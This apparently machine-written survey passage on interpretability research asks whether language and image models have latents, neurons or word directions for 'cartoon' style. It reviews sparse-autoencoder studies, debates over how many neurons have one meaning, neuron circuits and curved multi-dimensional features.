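The steered drawings kept the bold colours and round shapes of the original face. This is weak evidence that the model represents style separately from content, because the prompt contained an example to copy and an instruction to use a similar style. The study did not test any latent for style. Its conclusion leaves open whether the model has features for aesthetics or artistic styles, and whether steering with them would produce meaningful drawings.

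### Writing style as a pattern of latents

Writing style raises the same problem, since a formal or comic register runs through a whole passage. Ronge and colleagues' sadness latent suggests that one latent can affect the tone of a story. But sad stories also differ in what happens in them, so the latent may have changed the subject as much as the tone.

*Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (2025) splits a language model at one layer and uses a sparse autoencoder to represent each style as a sparse combination of latents. Gradient descent then changes these latents in small steps to move the text from one style to another. This is a practical way to control a style even if the autoencoder has no single latent for it, so the method's success would not show that such a latent exists.

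*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of whether individual latents consistently accompany recurring habits in books written by a model. It uses trained dictionaries with 82,944 latents, 64 of them active on each token. A latent that accompanies a habit throughout a book could also reflect the book's subject or characters, so a convincing test would need the same story in several styles.

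There is little evidence here of a latent for "cartoonish" prose. Such a latent should fire on a story in which a character runs off a cliff and hangs in the air, but not on a sober history of Disney. The labels and promoted words of the published "cartoon" latents in language models concern cartoons as a subject, so these latents would probably do the opposite.

### A cartoon latent in an image generator

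Image generators are a better place to look for a drawing style because they have to produce one. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on SDXL Turbo, which turns random noise into a picture that matches a written prompt. They chose the four blocks that most affect the picture, out of the eleven that use the prompt. Each dictionary had 5,120 latents and learned from pictures for 1.5 million prompts.

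Each block works on a 16 by 16 grid, so a latent has 256 values for one picture. To find the pictures that best illustrate a latent, Surkov and colleagues average its values over the grid:

score for a picture = (sum of the latent's 256 values) ÷ 256

This average suits a style, because a latent that is moderately active everywhere can outrank one that is strongly active in a small area. The top examples for latent 4998, which the researchers chose as an illustration, include a cartoon bee in a hat, a cartoon bear in a purple shirt and two cartoon pictures of the same man. Anime characters activate a separate latent, 4074. The researchers also turned on what they call a "cartoon feature", probably latent 4998, across the whole picture during generation.

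All three of those prompts contain the word "cartoon", so the latent might respond to the word, to the look of the picture being generated, or to both. One could test this by comparing its response to "a bee drawn with thick outlines and huge eyes" with its response to "a photograph of a cartoon museum".

The latent's position in the network is also informative. The researchers describe one of the four blocks as responsible for composition, one for local detail and one for style, while the role of the remaining block is unclear. The table averages the results for the latents in each block.

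| Block | Apparent role | Similarity to "texture" | Colour spread | Change inside the active area, relative to outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 0.16 | 86.2 | 1.3 times |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 0.14 | 84.7 | 2.2 times |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 0.18 | 86.3 | 2.7 times |
| up.0.1 | Colour and style | 0.20 | 73.8 | 3.1 times |

For the texture column, Surkov and colleagues turned on one latent with an empty prompt and measured how well the picture matched the word "texture". Photographs of real textures scored 0.18. A low colour spread means a latent tends to fire on areas of similar colour. The last column shows how much more a moderate increase in the latent changed the picture where the latent was active than where it was not.

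The cartoon latent is in the composition block, not the style block. Switching off the composition block's contribution changes the sizes, positions and framing of objects, while the style block supplies most of the colours and textures. Selected latents from the style block include ones for tiger stripes and giraffe patterns.

The style block had a larger role in a second experiment. The researchers generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a photograph of a clown and a clown in pixel art. They found the latents that differed most between the two pictures and copied them from one to the other. For the 47 pairs that differed in style, most of these latents came from the style block. Few came from the composition block for any kind of edit, which surprised the researchers because latents such as 4998 had strong effects when tried by hand.

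Cartoon style may depend on both blocks. The composition block affects proportions, such as huge eyes and a small body, while flat colours are more typical of the style block. Alternatively, SDXL Turbo may treat "cartoon character" as a kind of subject, as it does "horse rider". The examples don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers selected latent 4998 for display, and other blocks may have cartoon latents that they did not show.

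Coverage was also incomplete. For each latent in the composition block, GPT-4o wrote a caption based on example pictures, and the researchers generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to that caption. On average, a latent fired on at least part of the picture in 60% of cases, compared with 6% for a random baseline, but it covered more than 30% of the picture in only 27% of cases. Poor captions, or pictures that did not follow their prompts, may explain some misses. But a latent for the style of a whole picture should usually cover much more than a small part of it.

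### Removing a style

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested style more directly by turning down one latent and checking whether the style disappeared. They used two other image generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, with dictionaries of 18,432 latents. An existing style classifier worked badly on pictures from these generators, so they trained a new one for each generator and kept the ten styles that the new classifiers recognised reliably. The ten include Comic Etch, Pop Art, Watercolor and Van Gogh, but not plain "cartoon".

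To choose a latent for each style, Xu and colleagues used a score based on shares of total activation:

score = share of activation in this style − average share in the other styles

If a latent supplied 5% of all latent activity in Comic Etch pictures and 1% in pictures in the other nine styles, its score would be 0.04. The latent with the highest score represented the style. The researchers then generated each style with eight subjects, including cats, trees and buildings, and five random seeds per subject. Varying the subject makes it harder to mistake a latent for cats, for example, for a style latent.

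Turning down the chosen latent gave an average style suppression score of 53.8% in SANA-Sprint and 44.0% in Nitro-1-PixArt. Turning down a latent for a different style gave only 3.5% and 1.2%. The effect was therefore specific to the style, which is better evidence for style latents than a collection of top examples.

However, much of the style usually survived, and the results varied considerably between styles. Other latents may carry the rest. The researchers also limited how much the intervention could damage the subject and other styles, so a stronger intervention might have removed more. They selected these settings from 15 dictionaries per generator, so an arbitrary dictionary would probably do worse.

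*D-Scope* also searches for latents by comparing a written description with the image patches on which each latent fires most strongly. A search for "red dress" can return a latent for dresses. Subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" before the search puts more weight on the colour. In SANA-Sprint, this raised the average improvement from steering by 40%, from 0.0218 to 0.0306 on a measure of how well the chosen region matched the description. Searching for "cartoon dog" minus "dog" might similarly find a latent for the cartoon style instead of one for dogs.

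Steering a single latent also changed colours and patterns better than shapes, such as whether an umbrella was open or closed. One latent may therefore give a dog the flat colours of a cartoon more easily than the exaggerated proportions. The study picked the best steering strength for each case and used the same image-text model to choose latents and score the results, so its figures describe what steering can achieve under favourable conditions.

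### From CLIP's neurons to shared latents

Before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to models that handle both images and text, they had found units that respond to both pictures and words. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Their best-known example responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. The neuron was in the part of CLIP that processes images, so it responded to pictures of the word, not to text input.

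A neuron that fires equally on a photograph and a drawing of Spider-Man responds to the subject regardless of style. A unit for cartoon style would have to fire on drawings of any subject but not on photographs. Good performance across media is therefore evidence that a latent represents an object, but it can count against a latent that is supposed to represent a style.

CLIP represents a whole picture or caption as one list of numbers, called an embedding, which avoids the difficulty of describing a style token by token. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, used sparse autoencoders and a related method to break these embeddings into units, and measured how far each unit favoured images:

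image share = average of image value ÷ (image value + text value)

A unit with the value 3 on pictures and 1 on their captions has an image share of 0.75. Yan and colleagues called a unit image-dominant if its share was more than one standard deviation above the average, text-dominant if it was more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal otherwise. Most units were cross-modal, but this would be true of any bell-shaped distribution, because about two-thirds of it lies within one standard deviation of its average.

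In their examples, two image-dominant units responded to repeated patterns and to things that were partly ocean blue. The captions that activated these units had less in common than the images did. Two text-dominant units responded to happy couples and to strong emotion. If this pattern holds more widely, the subject of a cartoon might activate a unit shared by pictures and text, while the look of its lines and colours might activate units that mostly respond to pictures. But the examples included only two randomly chosen units from each group, and none concerned cartoons.

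Lee, Kwon and colleagues (*Same Concept, Different Directions*, 2026) found that even an ordinary subject can have one direction for pictures and another for text. They trained separate dictionaries on image and text embeddings from four CLIP-type models, then matched latents that fired on the same image-caption pairs. In CLIP, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.58. For policemen, the cosine similarity was 0.50. Both similarities are below 0.7, the usual threshold for counting two latents as the same.

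Because of this difference, splitting the concept into two latents lets a single dictionary reconstruct embeddings more accurately without becoming less sparse. Suppose the two baseball directions have length 1. If the dictionary used one latent for both, with a direction halfway between them, the squared error on either would be (1 − 0.58)/2, or 0.21. Two separate latents would have no error, and only one would need to be active at a time, since an embedding comes from either a picture or a text. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version of this argument for dictionaries with enough latents, and show that methods that force the two directions to share a latent lose some accuracy.

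The angles may be partly due to training the two autoencoders separately. But in all four models, even pairs of latents that fired together very consistently tended to have different directions.

Models that answer questions about pictures are a closer comparison with language models. LLaVA 1.5, for example, converts a picture into tokens and gives them to a language model together with the text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the 1% of latents that fired most strongly on pictures of a class of object with the 1% that fired most strongly on text about that class. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes it examined. This is weaker than finding one latent for the concept, since 1% of a dictionary with 50,000 latents is 500 latents. The paper also calls these results preliminary.

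The latents a dictionary finds in such a model may also depend on the dictionary's training data. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained dictionaries on both image and text tokens, using 1.2 million captioned pictures, and stresses the need to balance the two. Training on text alone can sometimes be enough, as it was for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. There is also some causal evidence. According to *SAVERA* (2026), Pach and colleagues showed that changing latents in the part of a model that processes images can change the text it writes.

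### The word, the picture and the style

One latent can respond to both the word for a concrete object and a picture of it. The clearest example is the eye latent in Claude, although it missed some eyes and the study did not establish that it was the only latent involved. CLIP has two baseball directions, which shows that even a concrete object may not have a shared latent.

No published latent appears to cover "cartoon" as a word, a subject and a style. The latents in language models mostly respond to the word or the subject. The one in SDXL Turbo fires on cartoon pictures, but its known examples also have "cartoon" in the prompt. Single latents can partly control artistic styles in other image generators, so a latent for cartoon style is at least plausible there. On this evidence, a model is more likely to use different latents for the word, the subject and the style, with some overlap,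 than one latent for all three.

SVG would allow a direct test in a language model. Researchers could draw the same dog in a cartoon style and a realistic one, and give each drawing the title "Cartoon" or "Dog". They would then average each latent's value over the code for the shapes, leaving out the title itself. The results for three latents might look like this:

| Drawing and title | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
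|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon style, "Cartoon" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Cartoon style, "Dog" | 0.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Realistic style, "Cartoon" | 3.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Realistic style, "Dog" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Latent A responds to the title, and latent B responds to the style. Latent C responds to both, and its responses to the two add together, so it would be a candidate for a latent that connects the word with the visual style. Testing only the cartoon drawing titled "Cartoon" would give 4.0 for all three.

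## Single neurons, word directions and multi-dimensional features as rival units

Comparing drawings of the same dog would sort latents by what they respond to, but latents may not be the right units to compare. The model's neurons are an obvious alternative, since they exist before anyone trains a dictionary. Another is a set of directions tied to words in the vocabulary. A concept may also need more than one dimension, in which case any single latent would capture only part of it.

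### How many neurons have one meaning

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the explanation alone. The score was roughly the correlation between the predicted and real activations. When the test included passages on which the neuron fired strongly, about 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, the level at which an explanation accounts for about half of the variance. On random passages alone, only about 0.2% of neurons scored that high.

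In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that this picture was far too pessimistic. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at the AI start-up Goodfire, which published the essay in October 2026. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many recent models use gated neurons, which compute

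h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and add h times a fixed output direction w to the residual stream. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor therefore acts as a gate, while the second can be positive or negative when the gate is open. At h = 3 the neuron adds 3w, and at h = −3 it subtracts 3w. One neuron could fire positively on cartoons and negatively on tax law, and Cammarata's count would treat these as two poles with one job each.

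The Hindustan Times reports that he also re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

| Model | Year of the estimate | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 1.7% | Neurons whose written explanation predicted their activations well |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | about 70% | Neurons in a sample of 500 with one main meaning |
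| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | about 90% | Neuron poles with one main job |

GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. The standards are very different. Suppose a neuron fires on "cartoon", "Pixar" and "comic strip", but also weakly on many other words. "Animation and comics" would be a fair description of what it mainly responds to, so the neuron would pass the 2026 standard. But it would fail the 2023 standard if that description predicted its activation on each token with a correlation of only 0.4, as it might.

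Counting poles also gives a higher figure for Qwen3-32B than counting whole neurons would. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one job, both poles would have one job in 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still have two jobs, one for each pole. The Substack newsletter thezvi, which calls the essay good work, also points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

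Cammarata makes several of these qualifications himself. He explains in a footnote that the share depends on how weak an activation one includes, how deep in the network the neuron is, and what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. He thinks a single score is only a rough guide and included one because early reviewers wanted a number. When he looked more closely at the strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron responds to one thing, because a neuron that responds to three related things would also qualify.

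### Cats, cars and V shapes

The essay's best-known example is the neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had used it for years as a standard case of polysemanticity. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires on foxes' faces and pool tables, but not on the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also fires on the nose of a bullet train and that round shapes inhibit it. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

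The pool table and the dobermann are the strongest part of this evidence. "V shape" correctly predicts that a pool table will activate the neuron and a dobermann won't. "Cats or cars" gives no reason to expect the pool table to activate it, and "animal faces or cars" wrongly predicts that the dobermann will. These predictions matter because two things nearly always fit some shared description. A neuron that fired on cartoons and tax law might be labelled "things that simplify people", but that label would be useful only if it predicted what else activated the neuron.

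Cammarata calls the more general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated. Similarly, a neuron could begin with "toon", extend to "cartoon", and end up firing on "animated short".

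If superposition puts concepts on the same neuron because they rarely occur together, the combination should be close to arbitrary. Recursive generalization instead predicts a chain of related steps between them. The extracts on thezvi describe a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of base64 and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings and found "pr" words. Bricken and colleagues also had to decode base64 to explain one of their latents, so a dictionary does not remove the need for this kind of investigation.

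Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting in dictionaries, except that the distinctions become finer as the model grows, not the dictionary. A small model might have one cartoon neuron where a large one has a dozen.

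The results for InceptionV1 are good evidence that its messy last layer had an ordinary cause. They are weaker evidence about language models, which handle far more concepts. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and his audits of language models preliminary.

### Replies to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay's standard for a single meaning was too low, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

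Nanda also worries about what a neuron's description leaves out. In a deliberately silly example given by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Knowing when two neurons fire does not tell us what later layers do when both are active. For example, a neuron might fire only on cartoons and, together with another, help the model classify texts as suitable or unsuitable for children.

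Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America also cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure is about the whole computation, so it does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, which is about whether individual parts can be described; someone could know the main function of every neuron and still be unable to explain how the model writes a joke.

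Cammarata expects that understanding the parts will help explain the whole. He compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, in which each solved piece narrows the possibilities for its neighbours. His expectation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far at the scale of a full language model.

### The technical paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

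They first tested how many neurons matter on a given token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations.

Next, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's firings by function instead of by the subject of the text. For each firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used it, then clustered similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that was much more important than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes.

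This method could distinguish cases that a neuron's top examples cannot. Suppose a neuron fires on both newspaper cartoons and animated films. If it affects the same later neurons in the same way each time, its function is probably broader than either subject. If it affects one set of later neurons for cartoons and another for films, it has at least two functions.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easier task than finding every passage that activates the neuron. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on passages of both kinds, and a cartoon neuron fires in one passage in 1,000. Then only about one in 54 of the passages it picked from ordinary text would activate the neuron.

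In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from the removal that such a replacement could have undone. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results support the claim that a short description captures much of what a neuron does when it fires strongly, but they do not show that the neuron is the only unit with that function.

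inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the result about sparsity holds for other models. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many of its strongest neurons each had to keep on every token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

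The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on an average token. The published dictionaries for the same family use between 10 and 150 latents per token at one site. This comparison is rough, because replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstruction also makes the model's predictions worse, by a different amount. But even if one neuron clearly represents "cartoon", thousands of others in the same layer contribute to how the model handles that token.

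inneratom-ai also found that the neurons in experts look selective partly because of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The test has not yet covered the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. A separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure is planned, so for now that figure rests on Goodfire's own audits.

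### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows that a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B makes "John" more likely both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about John the Evangelist. Someone who read only the texts that activate the neuron might conclude that it mixes computer security with the Bible. An existing automatic description of when it fires does not mention "John".

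Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, therefore classified neurons by what they contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. The 1% figure also depends on which concepts count as unrelated, as does the count of neurons with one job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text, without training on labelled examples. The neurons usually did better than a keyword search but worse than trained classifiers. Steering with a neuron's output direction worked about as well as trained methods. This difference between detection and steering resembles the results for latents, where the two also turned out to be different tasks.

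A neuron can track a property of a whole passage. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes one in the first layer of GPT-2 small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Some attention heads in that layer spread their attention over a long stretch of text, mostly regardless of its content. Their combined output is close to a running summary of the surrounding words, which the neuron can take as input. A signal too weak to detect on any one token could become clear in such a summary, so it is possible that a neuron could also detect cartoonish prose. However, dialect is much easier to detect from spelling than style is, and nobody appears to have found a neuron for cartoonish prose.

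### Circuits made of neurons

Whether individual neurons are interpretable is a separate question from whether a small number of them can account for a behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the second question in Llama 3.1 8B, using a task in which the model must choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". After "The parents", it should prefer "are". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

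To find the neurons involved, Arora and colleagues compared each sentence with a version in which the number of the noun had changed. They estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation by how strongly the choice of verb depended on that activation. They then kept the highest-ranking neurons as the circuit and set the others to their average values. The main measure was faithfulness:

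faithfulness = (result with only the circuit − result with neither) ÷ (result with the full model − result with neither)

Here the result is the score for the correct verb minus the score for the wrong one. If it is 4.0 for the full model, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0 when every neuron has its average value, faithfulness is 3.8/4.0, or 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but keeps everything except the circuit. It should be close to zero. If it isn't, neurons outside the circuit can do the same job.

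Circuits of about 200 neurons got nearly perfect scores on both measures, so they were as sparse as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder latents. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier work, partly because it measured the MLP after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons directly gave circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating importance closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents.

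Completeness matters for the earlier tests of necessity, which removed one latent at a time, because a low score rules out backup neurons outside the circuit that could have chosen the right verb. But grammatical number is an unusually simple concept, with only two values, and even here the unit was a group of 100 or 200 neurons. In a second task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer.

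The largest Gemma 3 model needed 286,000 neurons because they had to preserve all of its predictions to within a small loss, while the 200 neurons here only had to preserve one choice between two verbs. A circuit for answering questions about cartoons would presumably need a number in between.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for recurring groups of neurons without specifying their function in advance. It calls a group necessary if removing it substantially changes the model's prediction, and sufficient if the prediction survives when the other MLP neurons in the same layers are removed. In one case, six neurons plus four that are always active were sufficient. The predictions with and without the other neurons differed little, with a median KL divergence of 0.053, where zero means they are identical. For many prompts,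 the search found no such group, either because it missed one or because the model's computation was not concentrated in a few neurons.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some concepts to have their own neurons and others to be spread across many. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that neurons should line up with individual concepts if the concepts are sparse and distinct, activations cannot be negative, and there are enough neurons. With too few neurons, the best code spreads concepts across them, and a sparse autoencoder becomes useful for recovering the concepts. Gated neurons can have negative activations, so the first result does not apply to them directly. But a model could have enough neurons for common concepts such as cartoons and still spread rare ones across many neurons.

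When a neuron has several meanings, researchers can label each one separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to split the texts that activate a neuron into clusters and explain each cluster. For example, one neuron has a cluster for causes and another for the use of prepositions. This makes the neuron easier to describe, but the unit for "cartoon" would then be one cluster of a neuron's activations. Researchers would have to check the context before setting those activations to zero.

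### Directions tied to words

A language model has an output direction for every token it can produce, which it uses to score that token as a candidate for the next one. If "cartoon" is a single token, it has its own direction at the end of the model. Anthropic's July 2026 paper on verbalizable representations also deals with directions tied to words in the vocabulary.

The output direction is less useful in the middle of the model, because later layers transform the activation before the model scores the tokens. One can allow for this with some calculus. Suppose we add a small change δ to the activation at a middle layer, and the later layers turn it into a change of about Jδ at the end, where J is a matrix of derivatives. If u is the output direction of "cartoon", the change in its score is

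u·(Jδ) = (Jᵀu)·δ

The vector Jᵀu is therefore the direction that matters for "cartoon" at the middle layer. For example, let u be (1, 0) and suppose later layers swap the two numbers of the activation. Then Jᵀu is (0, 1), so the second number of the middle activation matters for "cartoon". Comparing that activation with u would measure the first number instead.

The matrix J differs from one text to another because attention and the MLPs respond to context. To get one fixed direction per word, researchers have to average J over many texts. The average will be a good approximation only if later layers treat the direction roughly the same way in each text. Shone and Dunlap offer some evidence that they might. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

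Because this kind of method trains no dictionary, it returns the same "cartoon" direction whatever the random seed, and it cannot split that direction or absorb it into one for Garfield. These are important advantages over a dictionary, but the method also gives a direction to every token, including "the" and the ending "-ishly". It would therefore produce a "cartoon" direction whether or not the model had a concept of cartoons. To establish that the model has one, researchers would have to show that earlier layers write to the direction when a text concerns cartoons, and that later layers use it for more than choosing the word "cartoon".

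Vocabulary is also a poor guide to the boundaries between concepts. "Cartoon" and "cartoons" are different tokens, so each has its own direction, while "cartoonish" may be split into several tokens and have no direction of its own. The direction for "cartoon" is the same whether the word refers to a Leonardo drawing or a Bugs Bunny film, just as the "John" neuron does the same thing for a program and an evangelist. A passage describing a cartoon character who hangs in the air before falling may not raise the score of "cartoon" at all if the next word is going to be "down".

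In the terms used for latents, a word direction is an output-type unit. It works well for finding words the model is disposed to say, even if they never appear in its answer, but less well for styles. The "say smile" latent in Claude changed the curve of a drawn mouth, so a direction close to a word can have effects beyond that word. An SVG experiment could test whether the direction for "cartoon" would also change the proportions of a drawing.

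### Weekdays on a circle

Using a latent, neuron or word direction to measure a concept assumes that one number is enough. Joshua Engels and colleagues challenged this assumption in a 2024 paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, using the days of the week as an example. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle, in order, with Sunday next to Monday.

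A circle needs two numbers. If the days are evenly spaced, day k has the position

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Two coordinates might just be two separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore counted a feature as two-dimensional only if it could not be split into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. "Political cartoon" would fail this test if being political and being a cartoon were independent. The weekdays pass because their two coordinates constrain each other. For example, a day with a cosine of 1 must have a sine of 0.

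The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the circle. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes in the rebuilt activations. In GPT-2 they found circles for weekdays and months. The latents in a group together captured the right region of the activations, but no single latent showed the circle.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. On the circle, this means moving 2/7 of the way round, about 103 degrees. When they replaced the part of the activation on the circle with the position of another day, the models' answers shifted towards the answer for that day. This is causal evidence that the models use the two-dimensional feature, at least for this sort of arithmetic.

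A dictionary could represent the same circle with seven latents, one per day. Each might have perfect precision and recall, so a researcher who tested them one by one would report seven successes. But the researcher could not tell from labels such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" that the directions for Monday and Tuesday are 51 degrees apart, while those for Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. That spacing allows the model to calculate with days, and it is a property of the group of latents rather than of any one of them.

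### What dictionaries do to a curve

Weekdays at least come in seven distinct values. Other quantities vary almost continuously, and there a dictionary has to divide up something that has no natural divisions. Suppose activations of length 1 are spread evenly around a circle, and a dictionary may use only one latent on each token. If it has n evenly spaced latents, the worst case is a point halfway between two of them, where the squared error is sin²(180°/n):

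| Latents around the circle | Angle between neighbours | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60° | 0.25 |
| 12 | 30° | 0.067 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.017 |
| 48 | 7.5° | 0.004 |

Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, so adding more always helps and there is no correct number. Rotating all the latents together by a few degrees doesn't change the average error. A curved feature would therefore produce both problems found when comparing dictionaries, because larger dictionaries would keep splitting latents and different random seeds would place them differently.

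In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters already on the line as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions. Dictionary latents each fire on a limited range of positions, and neighbouring ranges overlap. Attention heads rotate the curve so that the model can compare the current position with the line's limit and determine whether the next word will fit.

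The researchers used the latents to find the relevant part of the activation, and the curve to describe the calculation more simply. But someone who had found only the latent for positions near the middle of a line might have given it a misleading label based on the words that happened to occur there.

Eric Michaud and colleagues (2025) argued that a sparse autoencoder might keep adding latents along a common curved feature, because this steadily lowers the loss, instead of using them for rare concepts. They did not establish how often this happens in real models. If it does, an autoencoder could lack a "cartoon strip" latent because it used its capacity to divide a curved feature more and more finely.

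### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, raised a more basic objection in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepted that models represent some properties as directions, but questioned the stronger assumption that everything a model represents is a feature of this kind, so that a complete list of features would fully explain the model. Finding more interpretable latents supports the weaker claim but cannot establish the stronger one, because sparse autoencoders can only return directions and would miss anything represented in another form.

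Smith borrowed an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which someone says that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This may be an accurate and useful description of how the program plays even if no line of code, stored rule or number represents the policy. The policy may instead result from how the program searches and evaluates positions. The preference is then tacit rather than explicit, because the program doesn't store it as a rule and consult it.

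As a defender of the strong hypothesis can point out, the tacit policy still comes from explicit parts. Researchers who had the full list of those parts and knew how they interacted could work out that the queen would come out early. But their explanation would depend on the interactions as well as the list. Someone who searched the list for "queen out early" would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the program had no such tendency.

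Cartoonishness is a good concept on which to try these alternatives, because it comes in degrees and may have several components. Imagine five versions of a story about a man who walks off a roof, ranging from a plain news report to a full cartoon in which he hangs in the air, looks down and then falls. If the model has one direction for cartoonishness, a single latent should fire more strongly with each version. If it uses a curve, several latents might each cover part of the range, as in these invented values:

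| Version of the story | One direction | Curve: latent A | Curve: latent B | Curve: latent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild exaggeration | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Comic anecdote | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Slapstick | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Full cartoon | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

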